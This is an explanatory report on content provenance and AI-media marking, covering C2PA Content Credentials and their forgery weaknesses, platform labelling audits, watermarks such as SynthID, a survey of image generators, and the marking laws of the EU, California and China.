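Starling Lab's first archive holds 55,000 testimonies. Other collections are much smaller. One that it built with Black Voice News, a Californian news outlet, contains almost 350 archived websites and more than 1,100 records, according to Walker (2023). The lab was still active in August 2026, when its *News & Media* page listed joint work with the BBC. Starling does not seem to publish a count of users, but evidence for a trial can be valuable even if very few people open it.

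### Fox's Verify

Verify, which the broadcaster Fox released publicly in January 2024, is closer to what the Times had in mind. Publishers sign articles and pictures and register them on a blockchain, and readers can check on a website whether a registered item came from the publisher. By mid-2024 Fox had registered more than 300,000 items, including 106,000 articles, according to Polygon Labs, which helped develop the system. The magazine TIME became the first outside publisher to join, and Fox was moving Verify to its own blockchain for more capacity. Fox does not appear to have published newer figures, and the 2024 figures don't show how many readers checked items.

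Much of the commercial interest is in licensing content to AI companies. Axios' *Fox Corp. launches blockchain platform to negotiate with AI firms* (2024) explains that publishers can use Verify to license their work to companies that train AI models. Programs on the blockchain, known as smart contracts, set the conditions for access. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenOrigins, which also uses a blockchain to authenticate newsroom material, had announced a marketplace for licensing that material as training data.

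Neither purpose strictly requires a blockchain. A signature would show readers that an article came from Fox, and publishers can license their archives by ordinary contract. Smart contracts may make it cheaper to deal with many small publishers, but they cannot stop a developer from copying articles from the open web.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

The blockchain tool with by far the most users is World ID, a digital credential unrelated to photographs. It is meant to show a website that a real person is behind an account, without revealing who it is. Its issuer, World, was co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman as the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of checking: a selfie, a government identity document, or an iris scan by a device called an orb. Each website chooses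 the level it requires. In April 2026, Tinder was extending its use of World ID from Japan to the United States, DocuSign was testing it, and Zoom planned to add it to video calls.

About 17.9 million people had signed up by then, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. Sign-up totals don't show how many people were verified or used the ID. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported that in April 2025 World had 26.1 million ID holders but only 12.35 million verified people. World also gave people tokens of its cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned, so some probably came for the money and may never have used the ID to prove anything.

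World needs a blockchain for its tokens, but it is much less clear that Zoom or Tinder needs one to confirm that a user is human. One small project listed by Chainlink, a blockchain company, checks World ID proofs through World's cloud service because checking them on a blockchain costs too much. A blockchain could make it harder for World to alter old registrations unnoticed, but a website would still have to trust that the orb or the selfie check had registered a real person.

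In June 2026, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported that the company behind World was laying off staff and reducing its presence in most countries. Regulators in Spain, Kenya, Brazil and elsewhere had resisted the company. It planned to concentrate on five countries and to charge the apps that use World ID, while keeping it free for the people those apps check.

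## Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin

The standard for Content Credentials, which took over the purpose of the New York Times's blockchain prototype, covers video, sound and documents as well as photographs. A photographer can use it to show that a picture came from a camera, and an AI company can use it to disclose that its model generated one. An honest photographer wants the record to survive, but someone spreading a fake wants to remove it, so Content Credentials could work well for authenticating photographs and badly for identifying AI-generated images.

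### One photograph from camera to feed

When a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, the camera adds a block of data called a manifest to the file. The manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the picture, such as the time, the place and the camera model. The claim ties these statements to a signer, and the claim signature makes later tampering detectable. Every manifest needs at least two assertions: a list of actions (here only "created") and a binding that ties the manifest to the picture.

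Anyone can make a key and sign a file with it, so a valid signature is of little use unless the reader knows whose key it is. The camera therefore has a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. Browsers check websites in much the same way. Software that checks the file looks for the authority on a trust list that the C2PA maintains. If the authority is not on the list, the software will not treat the signer as trusted, even if the record is intact.

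When an editor then crops the picture, it no longer matches the camera's manifest. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest, with its own signature and the action "edited", and attaches the camera's manifest as an "ingredient". The program first checks the camera's manifest and stores the result, so a reader can later trace the picture back to the camera. C2PA accepts that some programs will break this chain. A later signer can then attach a new record, which readers can rely on only as far as they trust that signer.

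The newspaper posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks and recompresses it. The picture looks the same, but this breaks a "hard binding", an exact hash of the file's bytes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts hard bindings with "soft" ones, which use a watermark in the pixels or a perceptual fingerprint. The network's software can read the watermark from the smaller copy and use it to find the original manifest in a database. *Content Credentials*, by the US National Security Agency and agencies in allied countries, describes "Durable Content Credentials", which combine signed metadata with both a watermark and fingerprint matching.

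A soft binding is less exact, so an attacker may be able to make a picture that matches someone else's record. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that a watermark linked to a signed manifest can still support a high-confidence check. Microsoft doesn't think fingerprints can support such a check. They can also be expensive to match at scale, though they may help a human investigator.

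### Five chances to lose the record

Even if most companies do their part, most records can be lost before they reach viewers. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 photographs if each step worked 80% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Step | What has to happen | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera signs the picture | 800 |
| Editing | The program keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own | 640 |
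| Publication | The newspaper's system keeps the record | 512 |
| Upload | The social network keeps the record or recovers it | 410 |
| Display | The network shows it to the reader | 328 |

If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, only about 33% of records (0.8⁵) reach the reader. Making one step perfect would raise this to 41%. For 90% of records to arrive, every step would have to work about 98% of the time. If a network removes every record on upload and cannot recover any, its users see none, even if every other step works.

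Social networks have ordinary reasons for removing metadata. They re-encode uploads to make the files smaller, and on most networks this removes the manifest from a picture taken with a Leica that signs its photos, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026). Metadata can also include the coordinates of someone's home, so removing it protects people who wouldn't think to do so themselves.

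The human rights group WITNESS has the same worry about Content Credentials. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells the group's example of a documentary filmmaker who wants to anonymously give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. When she installed her production software, which supports the standard, she entered her name, email address and country. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains that the specifications let people remove some sensitive details and are meant to let creators choose what to include, but companies may not build their products that way.

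A network could keep the signed record and remove only the sensitive parts. That takes engineering work, and networks seem to have been slow to do it. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at Berkeley, told the online publication Indicator that disclosing AI content "is not the highest priority for platforms".

### Cameras, phones and AI generators

Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative began promoting signed records of a file's origin in 2019. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic then founded the C2PA in February 2021 to write a common standard. The C2PA released its first full specification in January 2022, according to its news page. Sony joined the steering committee that March, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon followed in 2024. By February 2026 the C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates, though this figure does not measure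 how many files anyone signs.

Camera makers were slow to adopt Content Credentials. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* dates the first support from Leica and Nikon to 2022, and from Sony and Fujifilm to 2024. When the photography site asked manufacturers in 2025 why they had not gone further, it found that many were waiting for news publishers to use the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras. In July 2025 Sony released the first camcorder to support the standard for video, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*.

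A signature alone cannot stop someone from photographing a fake on a screen, so Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also checks that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject. As of December 2026, this service for photographers covers only still images.

Phone makers made different choices about what to sign. Google's Pixel 10 signs photographs as people take them. When Samsung's Galaxy S25 launched in 2025, it added a record only to pictures edited with AI. PetaPixel called this backward, because Samsung was marking the doubtful pictures and leaving owners with no way to prove that untouched ones were real.

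AI companies had an easier task because they control the software that makes the picture. OpenAI and Google attach Content Credentials to what their models generate, and Adobe (2024) reported that Amazon would do the same for images from its Titan generator. But the Washington Post found in October 2025 that OpenAI left the credentials out of videos made through the developer version of its Sora generator.

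The C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025. To get a product on the public list of conforming products, a company must sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that the product follows the specifications. The programme also defines security levels, so that checking software can distinguish a well-protected signing device from a weaker one.

### Social networks and Meta's softened label

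Twitter joined the C2PA in May 2021. Its membership ended after Elon Musk bought the company, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). TikTok joined in 2024, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* described it as the first major social network to support the standard. LinkedIn and Meta promised that year to use the standard to label AI content, and Pinterest did so in April 2025.

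Meta's experience shows why a social network might hesitate to display what it finds in the metadata. Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024, according to *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study it supplied to Partnership on AI. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The Jerusalem Post reported that former White House photographer Pete Souza was among those who complained.

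The metadata on such pictures accurately recorded that someone had used an AI tool, but the label implied that AI had made the whole picture. On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users can click for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that the policy was still harder on photographers who used Photoshop than on people who used image generators that add no metadata.

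The new label is harder to dispute but less useful, because it applies to both a photo with one speck retouched and a completely invented scene. A manifest can contain enough detail to distinguish these cases. Microsoft suggests showing users which part of a picture has changed, which would probably have prevented much of Meta's trouble.

Networks and search companies have since gone further. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that uploaders can no longer remove YouTube's AI label when the signed record shows that AI generated the whole video. Meta uses the standard to label advertisements made with other companies' AI tools, according to Social Media Today. Google was adding checks to Gemini, Search and Chrome in 2026, according to the marketing firm Passionfruit. Apple had begun to engage with content authenticity efforts by October, according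 to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

In July 2026 TikTok moved up to the C2PA's steering committee. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had by then labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations. The announcement does not give separate figures for each method or estimate how many AI-generated items TikTok missed.

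### What happens to uploaded files

The Washington Post tested Content Credentials in October 2025 with one video from Sora. Its reporters confirmed that the file contained a record with the words "Created using Generative AI", then posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video is too few to estimate a success rate. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, but TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use the standard for video.

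Indicator ran larger tests. In its first audit, also published in October 2025, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, describes a later test in which a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

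The news industry's standards body, IPTC, worked out why so many labels were missing. The table combines its explanation with Indicator's results.

| Platform | Share labelled | Whose files it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
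| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's |

OpenAI and Google had put their disclosures in C2PA manifests but used different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Meta had put its disclosures in ordinary, unsigned metadata, which LinkedIn did not check. Instagram seemed to check only unsigned metadata. IPTC recommends that every AI company use both kinds of metadata. This would take little effort and might recover the third missing from LinkedIn's 67%, which appears to be just Meta's share of the test files.

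Meta had been on the C2PA's steering committee for a year and a half by then. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, criticised the company for the same inconsistency. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a fake Facebook video of destruction in Haifa, which received more than 700,000 views in June 2025. Six users reported it, but Meta did not label it. Meta could automatically label only still images and relied on uploaders to declare AI-generated video, which someone posting a fake war video has no reason to do. The Board told Meta to attach Content Credentials to everything its own AI tools make and to display them wherever they are available.

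The records are very rare on ordinary websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* gives results from a crawler that downloads images from websites, mostly news sites judging by those it lists, and checks each image for a manifest. By 1 July 2026 it had found 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one had been altered after signing, probably by a website's own software, and one had an expired certificate.

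Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker appears among the signers, though a file signed by Adobe may contain an older manifest from a camera. The crawl can't distinguish pictures that nobody signed from pictures that lost their records before publication, and in either case the reader has no record to check.

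### Forged and contradictory records

The records that do survive are signed, but they are less secure than they appear. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) carried out the first formal analysis of the standard, modelling its protocols mathematically and looking for ways to defeat them. The team came mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher from the National Security Agency.

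The specifications claim that checking software will detect any tampering with the record and any change to the parts of the file that the signature covers. The team added three requirements it considers essential for any such system: the signer and the checker should agree on when the signing took place, different checkers should reach the same verdict, and nobody should be able to change any part of the file unnoticed. It found that the specifications met none of these five security goals.

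Much of this comes from the C2PA's decision, partly for privacy reasons, to make checking for revoked certificates optional. An issuer revokes a certificate when an unauthorized person gets the signing key. A checker that skips this step can therefore follow the specifications and still accept a forgery.

Nikon launched its authenticity service in August 2025 on the Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and other professionals. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let him get a genuine Nikon signature for a picture the camera had not taken. He later used it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* quotes an email in which Nikon told customers that it had confirmed the problem on 4 September. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity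 certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon paused the service and promised to revoke every certificate it had issued.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that pausing the service only stopped new users from getting certificates. Nikon also switched off its checking site, but according to heise online's *Photo news*, other sites continued to accept the forgeries. The company revoked the certificates in November. More than six months later, Golaszewski and colleagues ran an AI image signed by the camera through two conforming checkers. Adobe's checker reported that the signature was valid and the other reported that it was invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

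The team also found less dramatic faults. It changed the location stored in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a conforming checker did not detect the change because the phone had stored the location outside the signed part of the file. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Such failures could be a problem for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

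The C2PA had answered earlier critics in September 2025, before this analysis appeared. It argued that the type of certificate it uses has worked for more than 30 years in applications such as websites and PDF documents, and that flaws in a badly built product are not flaws in the specifications. It also pointed out that signers can add a trusted timestamp, which keeps a record valid after the certificate expires, and that the specifications recommend storing proof that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

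Golaszewski and colleagues agree that the underlying cryptography is sound. The timestamp is a fair answer to the Arizona problem if officials add it in time. But the C2PA's reply doesn't deal with revocation, because a recommendation to signers doesn't oblige any checker to look for revocations. The C2PA also presents the conformance programme as allowing outside testing, while Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' self-reports. The C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the specifications, in January 2026, but version 2.4, in April, dealt with none of the team's remaining concerns.

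Google's Pixel camera app had the programme's highest security rating, but security researcher Buchanan defeated it too in August 2026. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image with a valid record identifying it as an unedited Pixel photograph, and a video that YouTube wrongly labelled "captured with a camera". Buchanan had tampered with the phone itself, and argues that nobody can realistically fix this weakness in existing Android phones. Microsoft had already concluded that a conventional camera without an internet connection cannot support high-confidence provenance, and recommended building secure hardware into such devices.

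Someone can also mislead people without forging anything. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an open-weight model, embedded a watermark identifying them as AI-generated, and signed them with a manifest that mentioned only editing in an ordinary photo program. The signature and the watermark each passed its own check, although they contradicted each other. The specifications permit this because they do not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. But Nemecek and colleagues used a certificate they had made themselves, so software that consults the C2PA's trust list would not have treated the signer as trusted. To pass that check, a real attacker would need to run the picture through a trusted company's editing program.

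The team proposes checking both signals together and flagging any contradiction. This method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The test's design partly explains the perfect score, since the team knew which watermark to look for and nobody was trying to remove it. A social network would need a working detector for every company's watermark, but a simple comparison would still catch forgers who make little effort.

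These findings matter more if people expect too much of the label. C2PA says that Content Credentials do not judge whether a record is true and are "not a cure-all for misinformation". Golaszewski and colleagues say that some of the standard's promoters have been less careful in their claims, and advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The research organisation RAND has also warned against overpromising on the security of such systems, according to Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*.

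### Proving a photograph real and flagging a fake

Most of the large companies that make image generators use Content Credentials to flag AI content, though Meta was an obvious exception in March 2026. Social networks have started displaying the credentials, but unreliably. Better software could fix much of that, as could the marking laws now coming into force. Deliberate deception is harder to deal with, because someone who wants to pass off a fake can remove the record or use an open-weight model that never adds one. The labels will therefore mostly identify AI images whose makers didn't mind people knowing they were made with AI.

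Content Credentials have shipped in cameras and phones as a way to prove that a photograph is real, but few of the pictures people see carry them. PetaPixel argues that proving photographs real was always the better goal, because once every real photograph carries a record, viewers can distrust any picture without one and no longer need to detect fakes. That would require almost everyone to sign almost everything. At the rate found in IPTC's crawl, a reader who distrusted every picture without a record today would reject 998 of every 1,000, nearly all of them without good reason. This rule would also count against people with older phones and sources who removed the record to protect themselves.

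The proof is more useful when a file passes through few hands. A picture editor at a news agency can ask a photographer for the original file and check it before it has been uploaded to any website or social network. She knows who sent it and can ring the photographer if something looks wrong, so a forged signature is less likely to fool her than it is to fool a stranger scrolling through a feed. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced in October 2026 that the British government was testing signed records on some of its own content, so that the public can recognise it. This is more ambitious, because those records will have to survive the same uploads as everyone else's.

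## Watermarks in AI images and audio, and the laws that require marking

An invisible watermark can survive an upload that strips a picture's signed record. The best known is SynthID, which Google DeepMind launched in August 2023 for images from its own generator and later extended to sound, video and text. Marking was then voluntary for American AI companies, and the largest had just promised the White House to develop it. China, California and the European Union have since passed laws requiring marking.

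### How an invisible mark works

The simplest image watermark changes the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. Nobody can see a difference of one step in 256, but compression rounds it off and destroys the mark. Newer watermarks use neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity* mentions designs that pair an encoder network, which adds the mark, with a decoder network, which finds it. Developers train the two together.

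1. The encoder receives a picture and changes many of its pixels very slightly.
2. The training program damages the marked copy by cropping, shrinking, blurring or compressing it.
3. The decoder receives a mixture of damaged marked pictures and unmarked ones, and estimates which are which.
4. The program adjusts both networks to reduce a combined penalty, *v* + *λe*. Here *v* measures how much the encoder changed the picture, *e* measures the decoder's mistakes, and *λ* sets how heavily the mistakes count.

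Over many rounds, the encoder increasingly produces patterns that survive the damage. A larger *λ* makes the mark more durable but easier to see. SynthID uses a pair of networks like this, though Google keeps some details secret because they would help people remove or forge the mark. For sound, Google's original method turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It marks that picture and turns it back into sound.

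The decoder produces a score, and the company must choose the minimum score at which its detector reports a mark. Suppose a hypothetical detector reads 32 hidden bits from a picture and compares them with an expected pattern. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches by chance half the time. Suppose each bit still matches 90% of the time in a marked picture that someone has screenshotted and compressed.

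| Matches required | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged | Marked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 97% |
| 28 of 32 | 1 in 104,000 | 21% |
| 24 of 32 | 1 in 286 | 0.3% |

A social network that checked 10 million unmarked pictures a day would falsely label about 97 of them as AI under the 28-match rule and about 35,000 under the 24-match rule. After Meta's trouble with photographers, most networks would probably choose the 28-match rule, even though it misses a fifth of the marked pictures.

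The mark can survive a screenshot because it is spread across many pixels, which the screenshot copies. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that there is no standard test of how well watermarks hold up, and that few systems offer guarantees against an attacker.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually leave out the watermark, because a separate program adds it after the model has made the picture. Meta has worked with other researchers on marks that the model adds while it generates the picture. These are harder to remove, but someone who can change the model's parameters may be able to retrain it until the mark is gone.

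### A test of 50 image generators

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) gives the best count of how many companies marked their images before the laws took effect. The researchers, at Maastricht University, first released their results in March 2025.

The team wanted 50 widely used systems with different business models. Ten were free tools from companies that had built their own image model, which the team found through Google. Another 30 came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google and Apple's App Store. The last ten were on Hugging Face: five of the most downloaded models that visitors could try on the page, and five trending apps.

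The team asked each system for at least two pictures, one with the prompt "A PhD student" and the other a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, the team asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. It then read each company's documentation and any public code, extracted the metadata, and ran the C2PA's checker and two public watermark detectors on the pictures.

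Rijsbosch and colleagues found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%.

| Type of system | Tested | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App uses another developer's model and names it | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App sells a model under its own brand without naming the source | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 |

The 38% is a generous count because it includes systems with weak marking. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, and six of those relied on unsigned metadata alone, which anyone can strip. Only eight systems had an invisible watermark, and in five of those it was missing from some of the test images. On the other hand, the study may have missed some marks. The team could not look for watermarks whose detectors the companies had not released, and it may have lost some metadata when it saved pictures from apps with no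 download button.

Developers' watermarks were often missing from the output of apps built on their models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open-weight image models, use a public watermarking library, but many apps that ran their models produced pictures without the mark.

Nine systems, or 18%, put a visible label on the deepfake. Five of them let users switch the label off or pay to remove it. Users of the other four could not remove it, and those four match the 8% given in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. All nine also labelled the harmless picture of the student, so none had a label specifically for deepfakes.

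Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies add invisible marks partly for their own benefit. Many of them also run social networks or search engines, or train new models on material from the web, and the marks help them filter out AI-generated pictures. A visible label, by contrast, makes the product less attractive, and some small companies use it mainly to sell subscriptions that remove it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that something is AI-generated.

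### OpenAI adopts Google's mark

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put SynthID, the watermark developed by its rival Google, in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It had already used visible marks on Sora videos and its own audio watermark in Voice Engine, a tool that imitates voices. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for signed metadata. OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July.

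One likely reason OpenAI chose Google's watermark is that many different marks are harder to check for than one shared mark. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that there was no reliable way to detect every invisible watermark, because many of the methods were proprietary. If 20 companies each used their own mark, a social network would need 20 detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged one unmarked picture in 10,000, together they would wrongly flag about one in 500.

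The law probably mattered too, since the EU's marking duty was due to take effect eleven weeks after the announcement. In its code of practice, published in June, the EU also asks companies to make their watermark detectors work together. OpenAI could meet much of this by licensing a working system instead of persuading other companies to detect a new watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, the voice company ElevenLabs, the Korean company Kakao and the chipmaker NVIDIA as SynthID partners.

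SynthID is now the nearest thing to a common watermark, but Meta has its own invisible one. Companies that use the same technique may also have separate detectors. At launch, OpenAI's public checker recognised only OpenAI's images, so someone with a suspicious picture might still have to try several companies' tools. Sharing a watermark also creates a risk, because an attacker's method for removing SynthID from Google's images might work on OpenAI's too.

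### What the three laws require

The laws give different duties to AI companies, to the people who use their tools and to the platforms that distribute the results.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Put a machine-readable mark in images, audio, video and text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Businesses and other professional users | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
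| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users | Add hidden disclosures to images, audio and video, offer users a visible label, provide a free public detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Look for standard provenance data, show users what it contains, avoid knowingly removing it | 1 January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let owners add a signed record of origin to what they capture | 1 January 2028, for new devices |
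| China's labelling measures | Providers | Add a label to the metadata, and a visible or audible one where content could mislead the public | 1 September 2025 |
| China's labelling measures | Platforms | Check for labels and warn users | 1 September 2025 |

Article 50 requires the marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, taking cost into account. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the exceptions, under which a system does not have to mark its output if it only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Removing a speck of dust from a photo should therefore not trigger an AI mark, a distinction that Meta's first label failed to make.

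The Act's duty to disclose deepfakes has a large gap because it does not cover private individuals. An advertising agency that publishes a realistic fake of a politician has to label it, but a private person who makes and posts the same picture does not. The only protection is then the provider's invisible mark, which helps only if the platform checks for it.

In Europe, platforms have little obligation to check for watermarks. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the EU code only encourages them to preserve the marks in uploaded files, and that it is unclear who would be liable if someone removed the mark from a deepfake and spread it. Other EU rules may require large platforms to reduce the risks from such content, but they do not require them to read watermarks.

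China requires platforms to tell viewers about AI-generated content, in terms that depend on the evidence. If a platform finds an AI label in the metadata, it must say that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it must say that it suspects the content is AI-generated. The hidden label is easy to strip before uploading, because China requires only metadata and merely encourages watermarks. A provider can also supply a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for six months.

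California has gone furthest, at least on paper, in assigning duties at every stage from the camera to the social media feed, though its law doesn't cover text. From January 2027, a large platform may not knowingly strip signed records from uploads if keeping them is technically feasible. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's 2025 test failed at this step, so the duty could help Content Credentials more than many more companies joining the C2PA would.

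### Delays and a softer code

The EU and California both postponed their rules. California's law, which *SoK* (2024) lists as SB 942, was originally due to start on 1 January 2026. An amendment in October 2025 weakened the law by delaying it to 2 August 2026, but also broadened it by adding the duties for platforms and device makers.

In the EU, Article 50 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, and legislators settled on 2 December 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that systems placed on the market on or after 2 August had no grace period, so a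 new image app had to mark its pictures from its first day, while the well-known generators most people already used had four more months.

Four months is not long, and the European Commission (2026) published its guidelines on the scope of the duties late, on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect in August. A company that had waited for the guidelines before designing a watermark could reasonably have complained about the August date.

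The code of practice turns Article 50's general words into concrete steps. Independent experts drafted it, with versions in December 2025 and March 2026 and the final text on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a provider that signs generally has to do the following:

- Combine signed, time-stamped metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone.
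- Make the marks withstand ordinary processing, such as cropping and compression, and attempts to remove them.
- Offer a detector, normally free, that does not retain the files people submit.
- Make its watermark detection work with other companies' systems by 2 February 2027, for instance through a standard interface or a shared detector.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can comply with Article 50 in another way. But each national authority can then require it to show that its method is adequate, whereas the European Commission lets signatories rely on the code's measures. The Commission's AI Office has also said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. This gives a company with customers in 27 countries a good reason to sign.

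The final code relaxed the demands on companies that develop models for others to build on, which was the main change between the drafts. Slaughter and May report that the first draft would have placed firm duties on such companies if they signed, while the final code only encourages them to build marks into their models. The change fits the law, because Article 50 applies to finished AI systems, not the models inside them. It is still a loss, because Rijsbosch and colleagues had found that many apps depend on a handful of model developers, and argued that robust marks are best added during model development. The duty now falls on small app makers, which may lack the staff to build a watermark and have little influence over the company that supplies their model.

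The code also does not specify how well a watermark has to work. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* warned in 2025 that policy documents expected watermarks to resist removal without setting any numerical threshold. The final code calls for low error rates, but a regulator would struggle to show that a detector that misses 20% of cropped pictures breaks this requirement, particularly because the law also allows for cost and technical feasibility. Common technical standards were still unfinished in December.

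### Who signed the EU code

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. About half were small or recently founded companies. When Indicator ran its test in August, it counted 82 signatories to the providers' section, which covers marking and detection. By 18 November, the total had reached 266, with 103 signatories to the providers' section and 219 to the section on labelling by professional users, so 56 had signed both.

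Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. Meta's signature was the least expected, because a year earlier it had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). But Meta was already labelling AI content on its networks, so signing the new code meant less change to its business. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), the company linked its signature to work it had announced in February 2024.

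Meta and Google signed with reservations. Google warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could make clear information harder to get, and PPC Land quotes a similar warning from Meta about "overwhelming people". The concern is reasonable, although the companies have an interest in fewer rules. The EU has its own icon for AI content, China prescribes a different label, and California leaves the visible label to the user, so the same advertisement could need three versions.

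Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI, TikTok and xAI were not on the providers' list in November. They have therefore not made the code's promises about detectors and robustness, and they may have to justify their own methods to regulators. They may still mark their content. Adobe helped found the C2PA, TikTok sits on its steering committee, and Apple and ElevenLabs are partners in SynthID.

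### Thirteen companies and their detectors

Journalists can use a watermark only if they can check for it. Soon after the August deadline, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies and tested those they found. They chose companies whose websites had enough monthly traffic to meet California's threshold. These were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, xAI (which makes Grok), Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the AI avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic because it does not generate realistic images or videos.

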